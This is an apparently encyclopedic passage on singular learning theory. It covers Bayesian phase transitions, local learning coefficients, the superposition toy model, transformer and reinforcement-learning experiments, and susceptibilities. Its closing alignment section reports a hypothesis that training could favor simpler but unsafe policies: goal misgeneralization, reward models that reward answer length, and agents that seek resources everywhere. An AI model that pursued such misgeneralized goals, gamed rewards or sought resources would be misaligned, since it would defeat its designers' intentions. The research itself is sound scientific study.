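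For a fixed model and finite n, the odds between the two regions change smoothly. In the example, the simple region holds 90% of the posterior at n = 372, and the complex region reaches 90% only at n = 900. The word "jump" describes the distance between the regions in parameter space better than the speed of the change.

The switch is sharper when the regions differ more. If both gaps are multiplied by 100, so that Δλ = 100 and ΔL = 1, the critical sample size is still 647, but the posterior moves from 90% in one region to 90% in the other over only about five data points. The change becomes abrupt in the limit of large n if the loss gap shrinks with the sample size as ΔL = c·(log n)/n. The log odds for the accurate region are then (c − Δλ)·log n, so as n goes to infinity the whole posterior goes to the accurate region if c > Δλ and to the other region if c < Δλ. This limit is artificial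 because it compares different problems at different n, whereas someone collecting data faces one fixed problem.

Random variation in the fit term blurs the switch further. Suppose the best parameter in each region of the original example gives a normal distribution with variance 1, and the two means differ by 0.141, so the divergence is 0.01. The log odds then vary between samples with a standard deviation of √(0.02n), or 3.6 at n = 647. About one sample in four would still favor the simple region at n = 1,000, and about one in forty at n = 2,000. In the version with gaps 100 times larger, the noise typically shifts the switch by about 43 data points in either direction, much more than the five the switch itself takes.

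*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) treats models in which several different distributions are equally close to the truth. The free energy then has a random term of order √n, which comes from whichever distribution happens to fit the sample best. This term grows faster than the complexity term, which is of order log n, so in a large sample a difference in λ between these distributions has little influence on which one the posterior favors.

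The free energy formula describes large n, while a transition happens at a particular finite n. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension and say that theory alone may not show whether the formula is accurate in the relevant range. For example, regular theory must eventually apply to the even mix of N(0,1) and N(0.3,1), and it predicts that the sum of variances in WAIC is about 2. But with 100 points, when the posterior is still spread along the line b = 0, the mixture notes report only 0.73. As n grows, the posterior will contract gradually toward the true parameter because no barrier separates that parameter from the line, so the two-region calculation does not apply.

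### Transitions driven by the prior

Changing the prior can also move the posterior. In mixture models, statisticians often put a Dirichlet prior on the shares of the groups, with density proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power α − 1. Values of α below 1 favor shares near zero, and values above 1 discourage them. According to Watanabe's 2024 review, the posterior has a phase transition as α varies. On the two sides of the transition, the posterior concentrates in different regions and the learning coefficients differ.

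The two-group mixture with only one real group, where K is approximately ½a²b², shows how this happens. The Dirichlet prior behaves like a^(α−1) near a = 0. By the rule (h + 1)/(2k), the coordinate a now gives α/2, while b still gives 1/2, so

```
λ = min( α/2, 1/2 )
```

If α < 1, the smaller value comes from a, and the posterior concentrates on the line a = 0, where the second group is empty. If α > 1, it concentrates on b = 0, where both groups have the same mean and share the data. At α = 1 the two values are equal, which is why the uniform prior gives m = 2. Both lines give exactly the same predictions, so the change may not be visible in the predictions even though it alters the number of groups in use.

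This case is closer to what physicists mean by a phase transition. As n goes to infinity with α fixed, the penalty divided by log n tends to λ, which has a kink at α = 1. At finite n the change is again smooth.

Kaji studied a similar effect in Bernoulli mixtures, which sort lists of yes-or-no answers into groups. He used variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that treats the group labels and the parameters as independent. He derived a phase transition for this approximation that depends on the priors for both the group shares and the answer probabilities. He also found that the best settings for prediction differ from those for discovering groups, and that finding a small minority requires different priors from finding the general tendency of the data. These results apply to the approximation, and its free energy need not have the exact relation to prediction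 error that holds for the true posterior.

### Locating transitions with a specific heat

In *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning* (2015), Tokuda, Nagata and Okada proposed a way to detect such transitions numerically. Their "Bayesian specific heat" is the rate at which the posterior average of the total loss rises with temperature 1/β. It equals β² times the posterior variance of the total loss, so it includes the covariances between losses at different data points, which Plummer's identity omits.

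Within one region, the specific heat tends to λ when β is of order 1/log n. Tokuda and colleagues state this limit without the restriction on β, but Watanabe's formulas include an extra term at fixed β, β²ν′(β), where ν′ is the derivative of the singular fluctuation. When the posterior is divided between two regions with different losses, the difference in loss adds to the variance. In the two-region example at n = 647 and β = 1, this adds about 7.5 to a baseline between 1 and 2, ignoring sampling noise. A peak in the specific heat can therefore reveal a transition even if nobody has identified the regions in advance.

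Tokuda and colleagues tested the idea on a regression model that represents a curve as a sum of bell-shaped bumps. They generated 100 datasets of 101 points each from a true curve with two bumps, adding noise with standard deviation 0.001. They varied β instead of collecting more data, and measured the effective amount of data as nβ divided by the noise variance. To sample from a posterior with several separate regions, they ran copies of the sampler at different temperatures and swapped parameters between them.

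In the two-bump model, the specific heat changed sharply twice, with plateaus before, between and after the changes. On the lowest plateau, the data were too weak to determine anything. On the middle plateau, both bumps in the posterior represented a single bump, and they represented two separate bumps only after the second change. A one-bump model showed only the first change, which the researchers attribute to the prior. The free energies of the one-bump and two-bump models crossed near the second change, at an effective amount of about 10,000, which the researchers took as the minimum needed to discover the second bump.

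Lowering β gives less weight to the same 101 points without changing their particular errors, so it is not quite the same as having less data. *Minimum required data amount in Bayesian inference* (2015) describes the changes more cautiously as "crossovers or phase transitions". A crossover is a change that stays gradual even in a large system.

The posterior does not always change sharply as β varies. It changed smoothly in Plummer's mixture simulations, but β varied only by a factor of eight there, whereas Tokuda and colleagues varied the effective amount of data over about ten orders of magnitude.

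## Internal model selection in neural networks and its use in alignment research

The posterior can also move between regions when the true function changes. Liam Carroll studied this in a 2021 master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, using small neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. (A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias if the result is positive, and zero otherwise.) In his first experiment, the true network and the model both had two hidden units. Carroll rotated the weights of the two true units toward each other until a single unit could replace both, and sampled from the posterior at each angle. Before the two directions fully merged, most of the posterior jumped to networks with one unit switched off. These networks could not yet reproduce the true function exactly, but they needed five parameters instead of nine.

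In the second experiment, two different arrangements of three hidden units produced the same true function. When Carroll changed one slope of that function, only one arrangement could still produce the function, and the other lost its share of the posterior. He suspects that the two arrangements have the same learning coefficient and differ only in lower-order terms.

Carroll counted parameters because λ may not be well defined for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, so the loss is not analytic everywhere. Watanabe has since proved a bound on the free energy of these networks that uses the parameter count of the smallest network able to represent the true distribution.

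### A learning coefficient for each critical point

Chen and colleagues applied Watanabe's local free energy to a network whose parameter regions they could describe exactly. They call the resulting trade-off "internal model selection", because the posterior divides its probability among regions of a single network as it would among separate models. Each region contains a critical point, a parameter where the gradient of the expected loss is zero. The local learning coefficient of that point is defined by the same volume law as λ, applied only to nearby parameters.

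Their example was the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The version here compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them:

```
f(x) = ReLU( WᵀW x + b )
```

W is a 2×6 matrix and b contains six biases, so there are 18 parameters in total. Each input has one nonzero entry, with a random position and a random size between 0 and 1. The columns of W are six arrows in the plane, one per feature.

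Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons are critical points of this model. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. In the 6-gon, all six arrows form a hexagon. In the 5⁺-gon, a variant of the 5-gon, the network outputs a constant value for the sixth feature.

The learning coefficient λ of each of these polygons is half its number of curved directions. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so the hexagon has one flat direction and 17 curved ones, and its λ is 8.5. The pentagon has three more flat directions, because the two coordinates of its unused arrow and that arrow's bias can also vary freely. This leaves 14 curved directions, so its λ is 7.

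| Critical point | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

To find out where the posterior concentrates, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets at each sample size and drew 3,000 parameters from each posterior. They classified each draw by the number of corners of the polygon enclosing its arrows and the number of positive biases. Most of the posterior moved from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700. Below n = 400 the classification became unreliable, and they caution readers to give little weight to any agreement with theory there.

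They had predicted a switch at about 600, but this number depends on two choices. The first is to include a constant for the prior density, which is lower at the hexagon because its arrows are longer. The second is to use the full squared errors from the table of polygons as the loss. The likelihood stated in the paper contains a factor of one half, so the loss per data point should be half as large.

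| Terms included | Critical sample size |
|---|---|
| Printed losses and λ | 445 |
| Printed losses, λ and prior density (the published prediction) | 601 |
| Halved losses and λ | 1,010 |
| Halved losses, λ and prior density | 1,320 |

The experiment therefore confirms that the posterior switches in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence that the formula can predict where the switch occurs. The calculation leaves out other constants that could also move the switch, such as the strength of the curvature around each polygon.

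### Estimating the coefficient in larger networks

In most networks nobody can count the flat directions. Researchers instead use an estimator that Lau and colleagues proposed in 2023, which adapts Watanabe's WBIC to the neighborhood of one parameter w*:

```
estimated λ(w*) = nβ · ( average of L_n(w) near w* − L_n(w*) )
```

The average is over a posterior with an added penalty, (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², that keeps the samples close to w*. Typically β is 1/log n. If the loss is quadratic, each curved direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), however sharply it curves. It therefore adds one half to the estimate, while a flat direction adds nothing.

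The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps and adds random noise to each. The estimates depend on the sampler's settings. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ must let the samples explore the minimum around w* without reaching neighboring minima. In the superposition model, the standard settings gave negative estimates of λ for some very flat critical points, although the true λ is always positive.

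Tests on models with known λ show a further limitation. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimated λ for linear networks with a narrow middle layer. The estimates followed the theoretical curve, but the fitted coefficients were 13 to 14% too small. For polynomial regression, a regular model, the estimates fell below the theoretical value, which is half the parameter count. Lakkapragada attributes this to singularities created by restricting the inputs to a short interval, but the restriction cannot create singularities because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. A likelier reason is that the coefficients of high powers barely affect the output when inputs are smaller than one, so the loss is almost flat in those directions. The largest polynomials also had more coefficients than there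 were data points (500). The estimator thus measures flatness at the scale the sampler explores, which can differ from the limit that defines λ.

### Does training follow the posterior?

People train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single parameter vector to reduce the loss on small batches of data. Chen and colleagues trained the superposition model this way on 1,000 data points, starting near a 4-gon. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched known critical points. In fewer than ten of the 30 runs, it dropped suddenly from one plateau to the next, and the estimated λ rose sharply at each drop.

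From this pattern they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that if training moves from one critical point to another, the posterior also moves between those two points at some sample size. The converse need not hold, because a barrier in the loss can prevent training from making the move.

The pattern of falling loss and rising λ is weaker support than it looks, because the formula for the critical sample size almost guarantees that a Bayesian transition exists in such cases, whether or not it is related to the path of training. A stricter test uses the order of the transitions. If training passes through them in order of critical sample size, each must reduce the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before. The observed sequences also fit this, although most of the λ values were estimates.

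There are several difficulties:

- SGD follows one path and can get stuck, while the posterior assigns weight to every region at once.
- Training steps are not data points. The runs reused the same 1,000 points throughout, so the posterior never changed while the network moved between plateaus.
- At n = 1,000 most of the posterior is near the hexagon, but no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that this transition may just be very unlikely at any given step.
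- For two transitions between variants of the 4-gon, the predicted sample sizes were so small that the neglected constants could decide whether a Bayesian transition exists at all.
- The loss is not analytic at the 4-gons, so Watanabe's theorems do not directly apply to them.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) explicitly assumes that SGD's preference at step t evolves like the posterior's preference at some sample size that increases with t. Nobody has derived such a correspondence for neural networks in general.

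### Tests since 2025

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of a linear relation between eight inputs and one output, and the transformer had to predict each output from the preceding examples. The relations came from a fixed set of M. A network could memorize the set or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for new relations.

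For M up to 128, the trained transformers behaved as if they had memorized the set. From M = 362 upward, they used something close to ridge regression. In the upper part of the memorizing range, they first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and λ. Memorizing always gives lower loss, but as M grows, its advantage shrinks and its complexity should rise. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks did rise with M, and it passed that of the ridge networks at about the values of M where transformers began to approach ridge regression before memorizing.

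Two results fit less well. The estimated λ stopped rising above M = 32, perhaps because the networks only partly memorized the set. The transformers with large M also never left ridge regression, although a Bayesian learner should eventually do so at any finite M. Carroll and colleagues list undertraining, limited capacity and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning as possible reasons. They suggest that training follows an "as-yet-unknown principle" that resembles the Bayesian one.

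*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. The proof requires that no sequence of actions earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This condition holds in deterministic environments whose optimal policy the network can represent.

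They tested the idea with a simulated mouse searching for cheese on a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner but could be anywhere. Training typically went through three stages, and they estimated λ in each for 25 networks:

| Behavior | Mean estimated λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
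| Goes directly to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell at each transition, as predicted. During the third stage the estimated λ slowly declined while the behavior stayed the same, which is consistent with a preference for simpler parameters when regret is equal. The theory does not firmly predict when the transitions should occur. Doubling every reward would double the difference in regret and so halve n/log n at the switch, without changing the task.

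Some transitions, such as grokking, don't follow the usual pattern. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and only much later finds a general solution, which can have similar training loss and lower complexity. Carroll and colleagues note that the basic trade-off does not explain a fall in complexity, though lower-order terms might. Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes, by analogy with the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and the relationship was weak, with a negative slope where the formula as printed implies a positive one. In the superposition model, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected transitions. The Arrhenius law concerns the height of the barrier between two states, which he did not measure.

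Barriers also matter in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which presents a Bayesian theory of how transformers develop components that copy earlier input. Its predictions matched networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, only after the researchers discarded runs stuck in poor minima. The Bayesian version of training cannot get stuck if it has any noise and unlimited time.

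Other researchers want to replace the posterior with something closer to actual training. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models long runs of SGD as diffusion through a porous material whose structure depends on the learning coefficient. Its theory does not yet cover adaptive methods like Adam. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) defines a free energy for a limited training time, in which complexity depends on how much of the singular structure that training has had time to reach. This free energy could distinguish two models with the same Bayesian evidence if one is harder to reach by training.

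### The posterior as a measuring instrument

Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in networks during training, can use these tools without settling the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Researchers take a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in training, and construct a posterior around it. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call this the checkpoint's "local Bayesian model". The method assumes only that the geometry around the checkpoint reveals something about the network, not that SGD reached the checkpoint by sampling.

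The simplest use is to track the estimated λ during training. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that earlier researchers divided transformer training into stages this way, many of which coincided with recognizable changes in internal structure and behavior.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues introduced a newer measure for language models, the susceptibility. It is the rate at which the posterior average of a quantity, such as the loss, changes as the data distribution shifts. To first order, it is minus the covariance, over the local posterior, between that quantity and the change in loss that the shift causes.

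Hitchcock and colleagues used susceptibility to choose training data. They trained a transformer to generate 16×16 grids in which a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top. The susceptibility at cells that had to be occupied to complete the path suggested that the network would learn this skill better from sparser grids. They then retrained the network on different mixtures, and it learned faster from those with a larger share of sparse grids. Simpler measures based on gradients gave a less clear prediction. In a second network, which simulated colliding particles, the susceptibility of the attention heads (the parts that pass information between particles) changed sign just as the network became good at predicting collisions. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no such signal.

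The retraining is better evidence than a match between two curves, because the researchers intervened on the data and the prediction could have failed. But both systems were synthetic, and the researchers did not systematically check how sensitive the results were to the sampler's settings. *Patterning* (2026) extends the idea by using susceptibilities to design training data that steers a network toward a chosen internal structure. When several solutions have equal loss, it relies on internal model selection, because the posterior then favors the solution with the lowest λ.

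### What this could mean for alignment

In his 2024 review, Watanabe describes AI alignment as making AI work without deviating from its designer's intention. He identifies three obstacles that singularities create:

- **Parameters have no unique meaning.** In many classical models one can inspect the parameters to see why the model gave an answer. In a singular model, inspecting them cannot show whether the model has learned what its designer intended. Treating all equivalent parameters as a single point does not solve this, because the resulting space generally has infinite dimension near a singularity.
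- **Priors cannot express beliefs.** If a weight has no concrete meaning, nobody can hold a prior belief about it. Watanabe recommends treating the prior as part of the model and choosing it by cross-validation or free energy.
- **The posterior jumps.** An abrupt change may be a normal part of learning, which makes faults hard to diagnose.

Watanabe does not propose removing the singularities. They come from the layered structure that lets networks approximate complicated functions efficiently, and they reduce generalization error.

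Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, offer a possible response to the first obstacle. They suggest looking for meaning in the ways that changes to several parameters offset one another, and they work this out for Turing machines, simple idealized computers. Each entry in a machine's code becomes a probability distribution, so the machine occasionally misreads its own instructions. For each entry i and input x, they count the single misreadings g_i(x) that make the output wrong. The curvature of a function closely related to the loss is then

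```
½ · ∂²H / ∂w_i ∂w_j = E_x[ g_i(x) · g_j(x) ]
```

so two entries are linked in the geometry when errors in them spoil the same inputs. In a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A, only four of 30 directions were curved.

Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different learning coefficients, and the posterior can favor one of them. Murfet and Troiani call this view "structural Bayesianism". A low λ does not necessarily mean a short program, because a machine that corrects its own errors has extra flatness, since many misreadings do no harm. These results are about Turing machines, and extending them to neural networks is a hypothesis.

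Elliott and colleagues warn more directly that internal model selection could favor a simpler policy over a safe one, even when the safe policy has slightly lower regret. By the formula for the critical sample size, with regret in place of loss, the simpler policy holds more of the posterior until n / log n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. For example, if training had stopped in the second stage, their mouse would have headed for the corner when its designer wanted it to look for cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The usual remedy is to train for longer, but the formula implies that when the difference in regret is small, the safe policy could need a very large amount of experience to overtake the simpler one. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off could favor reward models that score answers by their length instead of their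 quality, or agents that seek resources in every environment because one general habit is simpler than many specialized ones. They have not tested either suggestion, and both assume that SGD makes the same trade-off as the posterior.
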